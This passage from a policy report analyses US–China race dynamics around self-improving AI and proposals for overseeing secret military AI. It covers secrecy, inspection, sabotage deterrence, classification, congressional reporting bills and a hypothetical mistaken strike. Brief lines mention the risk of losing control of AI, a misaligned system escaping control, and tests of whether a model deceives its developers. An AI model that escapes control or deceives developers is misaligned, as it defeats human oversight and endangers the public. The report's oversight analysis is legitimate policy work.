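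Beliefs of this kind also shape advice inside government. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants considered what the United States should do if China reached human-level AI first. Their views on how much the first country would gain affected how seriously they took options that could destabilise relations with China.

For now, China's government doesn't seem to expect a sudden jump in AI capability. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese officials' views describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. China's position could change quickly if a secret American project were revealed.

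War could also start because both sides expect to win. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments may reach opposite conclusions about who is stronger because AI capabilities are hard to measure. One of them might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Fearon notes that uncertainty could also discourage war, since a general who can't be sure his own systems work may be less willing to start one.

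Sarah Kreps thinks this kind of ambiguity is the main danger. She argues that a faster, more transparent race might be safer because rivals would spend less time guessing. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, and a fast race in secret would combine both dangers.

### When states hide or reveal what they can do

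The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied in 2020 how states decide whether to reveal a secret military capability. Revealing it may deter or intimidate a rival, but it also lets the rival prepare a defence. States therefore have more reason to reveal a capability that a rival can't easily counter, or that they could replace, and to hide one that would stop working once the rival knew about it. For example, a country loses little by announcing a nuclear test, but if it revealed that it could read its enemy's radio messages, the enemy would change its codes and the ability would become nearly worthless.

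Many of the discoveries AI might make in a data centre, such as a flaw in a rival's software or a better way to pick out a submarine's signal, would be worth hiding on these grounds. They would also be easy to hide, because research there needs no test flights that other countries can watch. Pruet and colleagues list discovery in a data centre with "minimal observability" among the main uncertainties for international security, because it could remove the warning signs that governments use.

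It is less clear whether a leading country should reveal progress in self-improvement itself. Green and Long's reasoning would favour revealing it, because a rival could do little to defend itself against a faster pace of research in general. But revealing a rapid self-improvement loop would confirm the rival's worst fear while the rival still had time to attack. The leader would do better to wait until an attack could no longer succeed. Rivals can work this out too, so a leading country's silence doesn't reassure them. Nor does a statement that its research is slow, since a country preparing a jump would say the same.

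In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect breakthroughs to remain fairly visible because competing companies profit from announcing them. That seems right about finished products, but less so about the pace of research. Anthropic removed much of the evidence about that pace from METR's report, and a foreign government would need it to tell gradual progress from the start of a jump.

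### Why inspection can expose what it checks

Inspections might reassure a rival when silence and statements don't. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare partly because inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, while anything they see may help the other side attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can catch cheating without giving too much of that help. In the 1990s, for example, American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, so his fear that inspections would endanger his regime had some basis.

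Nuclear inspections are easier than AI inspections because nuclear material passes through a few specialised plants. Vaynman and Volpe note that an inspector who visits a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Because AI is dual use, however, thoroughly checking a model could expose algorithms and training data that both companies and the armed forces rely on.

The problem is worse for self-improving AI. To judge whether AI was doing the research, and how fast, an inspector would probably have to read the research records, which would also contain the discoveries. An inspector who confirmed that a laboratory's AI was improving itself slowly might therefore also learn how to build one that improves faster.

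Brundage suggests a narrower check. A chip can carry out only so many calculations a second, and the most advanced chips come from a few suppliers, so inspectors could account for how a country uses most of its computing power. They would then try to shrink the remainder, which he calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level. This would reveal far less than reading research records would, but it would miss a discovery that needed few chips.

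Even a fairly weak inspection could prevent an attack. Suppose the follower in the model thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a jump and would attack at that level of risk. Suppose also that inspectors detect preparations for a jump 60 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the follower's estimate drops to about 9 per cent (0.08 divided by 0.88) and it waits. If the inspectors could detect only 30 per cent of jumps and found nothing, the estimate would drop only to about 15 per cent, and the follower would still attack.

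However, inspectors who find preparations will trigger the war they were meant to prevent, unless the two sides can agree on a way to stop the project. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical study of the race, similarly finds that verification slows the race while the AI is under development but adds instability near the end, when one side may be able to break out.

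### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect countries to attack a rival's AI project before it can give that rival dominance. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every country expected its rivals to wreck any attempt to build superintelligence, none would try. The attacks could begin with hackers quietly spoiling a training run and escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

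States have sabotaged one another's weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's atomic research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These precedents are only partly encouraging, because Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built its arsenal anyway.

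Mazarr, who also works at RAND, thinks the threat isn't credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that there is no obvious threshold for attacking, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. He thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because nuclear deterrence worked when neither side could get away with striking first, while MAIM would make striking first the normal response to an ambiguous danger.

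Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommended, so the sensible course is to make those threats more stable. Delaney adds that a threat can work without a precise threshold. NATO countries have never specified what a Russian drone must do before they shoot it down, but Russia is still more cautious than it would be if they never shot drones down. Starting with small attacks could also show a rival where the limits are and leave time to negotiate.

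Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that threats or acts of sabotage will delay AI development by at least six months. This is the product of three probabilities: 70 per cent that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, 60 per cent that China then carries out sabotage serious enough to cause that delay, and 60 per cent that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can find each step likely and still doubt that the delay will happen.

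Secrecy is a particular problem for MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says a stable standoff would require each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. A hidden, well-defended data centre would prevent both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security made covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney notes that a government that wanted MAIM to work might build its data centres far from cities and avoid the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor the work and attack without killing many people. Weaker security would also make its models easier for criminals and spies to steal.

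### RAND's Rideout strategy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the transition to human-level AI, whoever develops it first. The country would make its AI industry harder to cripple, so that attacking it would seem pointless, and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy isn't meant to win the race to human-level AI or slow it down.

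In the two-period model, preparations like these could work for either country. If the follower could keep its later chance of winning at 40 per cent or more even after a jump, it would have no reason to attack, however likely it thought the jump was. It might do so by dispersing its missiles and rebuilding its networks so that losing one part didn't disable the rest. It would not need to know what was happening in the leader's data centres, which is a big advantage when research is secret.

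Protection is expensive, though, and a country has to pay for it in advance. In the RAND collection, Mueller points out that an attacker can choose to strike whatever weak points remain, and that private companies may resist paying for backup facilities they don't expect to need. Some attacks are so cheap that a rival might try them even with very little hope of success.

Better defences may also frighten a rival. If the United States moved its data centres underground, China could no longer count on stopping a sudden American advance in AI at the last moment, and might act before the move was finished. Mueller accepts that a country can't maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures others. He recommends starting with measures that threaten nobody, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace cyberattacks.

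Mazarr's own proposal is similar but adds a formal pledge by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. A stronger country could break this pledge, as it could any other promise. But the pledge would require little of either country, and Mazarr sees it only as a base for further agreements.

### Negotiated limits

Countries could instead agree to slow or limit the most dangerous research. Such an agreement would address the cause of the fear, and it could also reduce the risk of people losing control of the AI, a risk neither side can eliminate by being first. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to prioritize safety measures, both its own and those taken with other countries, over racing.

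*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why two rivals might fail to hold back even if both understood the danger. In its model, each country counts only its own losses from a disaster, which are half of the combined losses, so both deploy the technology too early. The study finds that sharing enough of the winner's gains with the loser would remove the reason to race. But a promise to share is another promise that nobody could force the winner to keep.

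Vaynman and Volpe think a treaty limiting AI itself is nearly hopeless because of the inspection problem. They propose a group of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by requiring special hardware or digital marks. This might help with weapons but would do much less about self-improvement, since the research that leads to a better weapon may take place in an ordinary company using ordinary chips.

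Brundage is more hopeful about limits on the most advanced systems and suggests ways to enforce them, such as cutting off supplies of new chips or remotely switching off existing ones. As a last resort, a coalition could threaten force. This resembles MAIM, except that everyone would know the rules before a country broke one. Delaney thinks the two approaches may support each other, because a government frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own research in exchange for limits on its rival's.

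Resilience is the easiest of these measures to begin, because a country can do it alone and without knowing its rival's secrets. Negotiated limits could remove more of the danger, but they depend on inspection methods that nobody has yet shown to work. The threat of sabotage may exist whether or not anyone adopts it as policy, and it is most dangerous when neither side can see what the other is doing.

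### Classifying AI research

Governments could also classify dangerous research to try to keep it from spreading. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how this might work in the United States, using the Atomic Energy Act as a model. That law makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Under a similar law for AI, officials could classify a discovery made by a company or university, and publishing it would carry the same penalties as revealing other classified information.

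Scientific secrecy has sometimes worked. In 1940 physicists in the United States, encouraged by Leo Szilard, withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made the same measurement incorrectly and ruled graphite out. They turned to heavy water instead, but could never get enough of it. If they had read the American result, their programme might have gone differently.

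The law would be a major obstacle to a ban on publishing AI research. The First Amendment protects academic research, and Mark and Scher expect American courts to treat such a ban as a prior restraint, which is presumptively unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A paper on making training 10 per cent cheaper would hardly meet that standard. The government has had difficulty blocking publication even of nuclear secrets. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

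No leading country wants terrorists or small states to have powerful AI methods, and classification could calm rivalry in that one respect by keeping the methods from them. Between the leading countries, it would probably make things worse. Published research helps a follower keep up, which makes a sudden jump by the leader less likely, and it gives the follower some idea of how fast the leader is moving. Effective secrecy would remove both benefits, so the follower would have more reason to fear a sudden jump and less evidence to judge whether that fear was justified.

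Rivals can also take new secrecy as a warning. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one. If leading AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, China's government would surely draw a similar conclusion, perhaps even if the classified work was unimpressive. Soviet spies also infiltrated the Manhattan Project, so its secrecy hid the work from the public better than from Stalin.

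Safety research would suffer because it overlaps with the research officials would most want to hide. To test whether a model might deceive its developers, researchers need to know how the developers trained it. Methods for understanding a model's reasoning may also help make the model more capable. Under a broad classification law, many university researchers and most foreign ones could lose access to this work. Those with clearances could continue, but fewer people would check their results, so a mistake about a model's safety could go unnoticed for longer.

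Classification could also stop countries from sharing safety methods with rivals, even when sharing would be in their own interest. In 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, publicly described the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons, partly because he hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The United States would likewise benefit if China used an American method for detecting misaligned models, because a Chinese system that escaped control could harm Americans too.

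A narrower law could classify only specific methods for speeding up self-improvement and leave safety tests and safeguards unclassified. Officials would have to distinguish those methods from safety work while the research was still new, and an agency that feared blame for a leak would have a strong reason to classify too much.

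## How can secret military AI be overseen?

Overseeing secret military AI requires someone outside the chain of command who can see how it behaves and has the power to act. Many American officials already have access to secrets, but they tend to learn too late or too little about a system's behaviour to stop a mistake from recurring. When assessing an overseer, it helps to ask what information they receive, when they receive it and what they can do in response.

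### Congress

Congressional committees can subpoena records and withhold funding, but they rely on the executive branch to tell them what to look for. In Just Security, Deeks blames weak oversight on thin staffing, limited expertise and politics. Patel adds that both parties see AI as the key to beating China, so members may not want to examine its military uses closely.

Congress has nevertheless required several reports, which *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces through the annual defence authorisation acts. The Pentagon must brief committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves or deploys. The act for fiscal year 2026 also requires it to notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice must be unclassified and identify the weapon, the reason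 for the waiver and its expected duration, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. The Pentagon doesn't have to send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

All these duties concern autonomous weapons, so they don't cover Maven, which recommends targets to people. The 2026 act orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not until January 2028, and only those with at least 500 users a year. A very capable tool used by a small targeting cell could therefore go unassessed.

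### Inspectors general, lawyers, courts and whistleblowers

Inspectors general can read classified test results and interview the people who use a system, as they did for Maven, but they can only recommend changes. Their audits are also slow compared with how often the software changes. If units adopt new models within 30 days of release, as Hegseth wants, a year-long audit may describe a model no longer in use. Their independence is also limited, as President Trump's dismissal of the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025 showed.

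Government lawyers see a system before other overseers do. Deeks wants them to advise on whether to use machine learning for a task and which data to use, which could prevent harm. But the lawyers work for the officials they advise, outsiders rarely see their advice, and engineers may retrain the model after the lawyers have approved it.

Judges can order the government to produce records, but only if someone brings a case. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is an exception because the government must go to it for permission to spy on particular people in the United States. Deeks expects its judges to ask about an AI system's training data and error rates. Patel doubts they would, and suggests that Congress require the government to supply this information. Even then, in the programme for spying on foreigners abroad, which had nearly 300,000 targets in 2024, the court approves only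 the general rules.

Lawsuits sometimes reveal military secrets almost by accident. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's AI chief filed in June in a case against xAI, the maker of Grok. He said Grok had contributed to work in Maven that led to more than 2,000 munitions being fired at 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. No reporting law had required the Pentagon to disclose this information.

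Whistleblowers, such as the Israeli officers who described Lavender, know how people use a system in practice. American officials can take classified complaints to an inspector general or to certain committees of Congress, but they risk prosecution if they go to the press. AI makes whistleblowing harder, because an analyst who notices three odd labels in a shift needs records from many units to tell whether the model is faulty or just happened to make more errors than usual that day.

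### Deeks's reforms

Deeks's main proposal is a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law for covert action. That law requires the president to approve each covert action in writing and to inform the intelligence committees. In the lecture that Handrinos describes, Deeks suggested that the president should also have to sign off on high-risk uses of AI. She favours procedural rules because legislators can agree on them more easily than on prohibitions, although her statute would also keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

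If Congress can't pass such a statute, Deeks wants it to at least require reports. Presidents already have to tell Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and a similar duty could cover certain decisions about AI. A joint committee with permanent staff would give members their own source of expertise, though the existing committees would probably resist losing work to it.

She also proposes an expert board whose members hold clearances, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The new board's staff could study how a system behaves over thousands of uses, which legislators don't have time to do. Patel supports the idea but thinks the existing board would need a much wider remit and more money. A president can also disable such a board, as Trump did in January 2025 when he removed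 three members of the privacy board and left it without a quorum.

Finally, Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about policy. The Pentagon would explain why it uses AI in military decisions, how it checks its data and how it trains people not to defer to the software. It could do this without disclosing targets or test scores. Patel thinks these explanations could be valuable or boilerplate, depending on how detailed they are, and she isn't optimistic because the agencies are so secretive.

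### Software that never stops running

Patel's most important objection is that notification laws are written for separate events. A covert action has a beginning and needs someone's approval, but targeting software may run day and night, and any of its thousands of outputs might matter. If the Pentagon had sent Congress a notice for each of the 1,000 targets it struck on the first day of the Iran war, one would have arrived every 86 seconds on average. Requiring it to report only the decision to switch the software on would have produced a single notice, probably years earlier.

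Congress would therefore have to choose which AI-assisted decisions or incidents to hear about. Every choice leaves something out:

| When the Pentagon must report | What a committee could learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first use of a type of system | Test results and planned safeguards | Everything that happens afterwards |
| After a major change, such as retraining | Whether anyone repeated the tests | Changes the Pentagon considers minor |
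| After a harmful incident | How a particular failure happened | Mistakes that nobody notices |
| Every few months, with statistics | Whether errors are becoming more common | Urgent problems between reports |

Combining these approaches would work better than using any one alone, but committees would need people who could understand the reports. Patel asks whether members would need simulations or case studies to judge a system, and whether they and their staff have the expertise to evaluate them.

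Patel's own remedies rely more on publication. Agencies did not have to publish the AI inventories that President Biden's 2024 memorandum required. She wants unclassified summaries, or a review of each inventory to see what officials could declassify. The surveillance court's published opinions suggest that agencies can release more about secret programmes than they usually admit. Preparing a detailed summary would also force an agency to consult its privacy and civil liberties staff, giving those staff more influence. Because Trump has issued his own memorandum, Congress would probably have to write the requirement into law.

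Patel also wants Congress to set minimum staffing for these offices and let them report directly to committees. An agency's chief AI officer now has to both promote AI and check that it is safe. Splitting the job would remove that conflict, but colleagues might then ignore whoever did the checking.

### A 72-hour notice for autonomous cyber weapons

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) makes the more specific proposal that governments should notify a legislative committee when they authorise certain AI systems to carry out cyberattacks. The paper sorts the evidence about such an attack into four levels.

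1. Technical evidence, such as traces in the code, shows which state's system acted.
2. Deployment records identify the unit or commander who activated it.
3. Command evidence shows that the commander who authorised it knew, or should have known, what kind of acts it would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones.
4. A legislative committee with access to secrets reviews the evidence for levels 2 and 3 and publishes a finding, with secret details removed.

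The first three levels concern legal responsibility, while the fourth has no legal force and is meant to let the public judge.

The duty would apply to offensive systems that can start cyber operations without a person approving each one and might affect civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorising one, the government would confirm to the committee that it had established levels 2 and 3 internally and had assessed proportionality. It would also describe the intended targets and foreseeable side effects, but withhold the underlying evidence. The committee could then question the reviewers in a closed session. Malik and colleagues expect this to discourage empty paperwork, because lying consistently under questioning is harder than filling in a form. They know of no direct test of this.

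They concede a serious weakness in the duty, which begins only when the government itself decides that the evidence reaches level 3. A government could therefore avoid the duty by never making that decision. They propose tying the duty to the authorisation of the system. The government would still decide whether a system counted as offensive or autonomous, which leaves some room for evasion.

Malik and colleagues contrast the 48-hour notice that Congress receives after certain operations against named individuals with the quarterly briefings it receives on cyber operations. They overlook 10 U.S.C. § 395, which requires written notice within 48 hours of certain sensitive military cyber operations, so the gap in American law is smaller than they suggest. But those notices follow an operation, so Congress may still not learn that commanders have authorised software to choose when to attack.

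### What other legislatures may see

The study also compared oversight bodies in other democracies. Most have access to classified material, but the laws that grant it often bar them from examining particular operations.

| Country | Body | Can it examine a particular operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Intelligence and Security Committee | Only if the committee and the prime minister agree that it isn't part of an ongoing operation |
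| Australia | Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | No, whether the operation is past, current or planned |
| France | Parliamentary intelligence delegation | Not while it is under way, and not the government's instructions for it |
| Canada | Committee of Parliamentarians on national security | Yes, but a minister can delay a review of an ongoing operation and must give reasons |
| Germany | Parliamentary oversight panel | Not one by the armed forces' cyber units, which are outside its remit |
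| India | Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to classified briefings |

Malik and colleagues find that at most one of the systems they scored, the American one, could lawfully receive the proposed notice today, and only for covert action. Three language-model instances separately coded the same laws and reached the same conclusion, though the researchers accept that this doesn't replace a second human coder. The comparison also leaves out some other oversight powers. Germany's parliament, for example, must approve most armed deployments abroad, and its defence committee can open a formal inquiry.

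Britain's committee can require documents from the intelligence agencies, and its remit includes the National Cyber Force, which the armed forces run jointly with GCHQ. It can publish its findings after the prime minister has reviewed them for secrets. The bar on examining ongoing operations only delays scrutiny of a raid that lasts one night. But if an AI system spends three years inside a rival's networks, the operation may count as ongoing the whole time. Patel's objection to notification therefore applies in Britain too.

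Malik and colleagues propose building on Canada's rule. The committee would receive a record when the government authorised a system, and a minister could postpone the full review while the operation continued. This reform would also need a maximum delay, because software that never stops running might otherwise never be reviewed.

### Companies and allies

Deeks hopes that companies and allies can restrain the government where formal overseers can't. Companies understand their models best, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it lost its place on classified networks after insisting on limits. Patel is sceptical because a supplier may misstate what data it used or how well its model works, and may refuse to share the details even with the government. AI companies also lobby for more military use of AI.

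Suppliers could still give Congress information, but this became harder around late November 2026. Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their work and to coordinate with it on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. A company that might have answered a committee quietly now has to involve the administration the committee is investigating.

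Allies have bargaining power because the United States needs their bases and intelligence. A NATO country could ask for test results before it let American targeting software use its radar data. The country would probably have to keep the results secret, so its public would have to trust that it had asked the right questions. An ally that depends on American protection may also decide not to ask for test results.

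### What states could disclose to one another

Governments usually promise transparency only to their own defence personnel, as in a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI that 54 states had endorsed by early 2025. Marijan calls this internal transparency and argues that it isn't enough. She cites a 2015 proposal from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for states to exchange their standards for deploying weapons and describe the kind of human control each system has.

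Weapons-review procedures are probably the easiest information to share. A government could publish the questions its lawyers ask, and how much retraining of an AI system requires a new review, without identifying any weapon. Other states could copy good practice, and campaigners could compare what governments do with what they promised, though publishing a procedure doesn't prove that anyone follows it.

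Test standards would give rivals somewhat more information, because a list of test conditions shows an enemy which situations the designers considered and perhaps which they missed. States could agree to test recognition models in snow, in smoke and among civilian vehicles, while keeping their scores secret. Marijan notes that countries worry about the level of detail even in such standards, and she doesn't expect them to share how they recertify a system for a new environment.

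Incident reports would be the most useful to share and the most sensitive. If a commercial model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, every army that uses it needs to know, but the report could also help an enemy hide troop carriers. Allies could exchange such reports privately. Rivals might discuss only the incidents that could start a war, such as a drone straying across a border. The American and Soviet navies did something similar under a 1972 agreement, meeting every year to review dangerous encounters at sea.

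Supporters of disclosure say that it builds confidence and lets scientists from other safety-critical fields suggest improvements. Opponents point out that the exchange may be lopsided because democracies tend to reveal more than authoritarian states. They add that deeper checks, like arms inspections, can expose secrets about the systems they examine. Exchanging procedures and selected incident reports avoids most of that exposure, but it would do little to reassure a government that already thinks its rival is lying.

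### Reporting bills in Congress

The defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 is the most likely route to new American rules. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require AI-enabled systems to record the data and logic they use to select targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the systems worked in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

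The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* says the bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities throughout the department. The House committee's draft would also extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That could bring software like Maven under the directive for the first time.

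Neither version is law. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, mostly because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain in mid-November, after Democrats won both chambers. Senators were still disputing unrelated parts of the bill in early December, according to Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. If the two chambers don't agree by early January, the new Congress will have to start again.

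Individual senators have proposed stricter duties. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require that congressional committees get 15 days' notice before the first use of a category of high-consequence AI, including software that supports lethal targeting. The notice would summarise the tests and name the people accountable. In an emergency, the notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment. Suppliers would have 72 hours to report a stolen model and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress.

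Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would make a designated commander accountable for every engagement. It would require records of the target data, the software's logic and the operators' actions, and a new review when a system's algorithms changed materially. Gizmodo reports that it would also protect whistleblowers. Both bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose draft mainly follows a different bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

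### A mistaken strike on a bakery

Suppose an American unit has used a decision-support system for two years. In January, engineers retrain its image model, and the new version sometimes mistakes snow-covered delivery vans for rocket launchers. On 10 March, the system recommends striking a van outside a bakery. An officer approves the strike after 20 seconds, and it kills six civilians. Two per cent of the system's recommendations since January contain the same mistake, but nobody has noticed.

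| Rule | Who would learn what, and when | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Present reporting laws | Committees would probably hear of the deaths from the press | Demand an investigation and wait |
| Deeks's presidential approval | The president would see the plan before the system's first use | Insist on tests in snow |
| The 72-hour notice | Nobody, because a person approved the target and it wasn't a cyberattack | Nothing |
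| Gillibrand's notice | Committees would see a test summary before the first use, two years earlier | Ask about snow, but not about the January version |
| Schiff's records | Investigators could see the image, the label and the approval time after the strike | Establish what the software and the officer each got wrong |
| Patel's published summaries | The public might learn within a year that the system exists | Press for stricter rules |
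| Deeks's expert board | Its staff could find the pattern whenever they checked the records | Recommend withdrawing the model |
| Incident reports to allies | Allied forces could learn of the fault once the Pentagon found it | Stop using the model in snow |

Some of these results depend on definitions. Schiff's bill covers weapons that use AI to recommend targets, and the Pentagon might argue that software which only advises an officer isn't a weapon. Gillibrand's bill requires reports of model behaviour that poses a significant risk to national security or to the department's operations, personnel or systems. Misidentifying a van might not meet that standard, even though six people died.

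The board has the best chance of preventing the strike, because it wouldn't have to wait for somebody to report a death. If its staff checked ten recommendations at random, they would have an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one mislabelled van. If they checked 100, the chance would be 87 per cent. The record-keeping rule matters so much because the staff would need the stored images. They would also need the power to see them without first asking the unit's commander. A check of 100 recommendations at the end of February could have led the Pentagon to withdraw the model before anyone aimed at the bakery.
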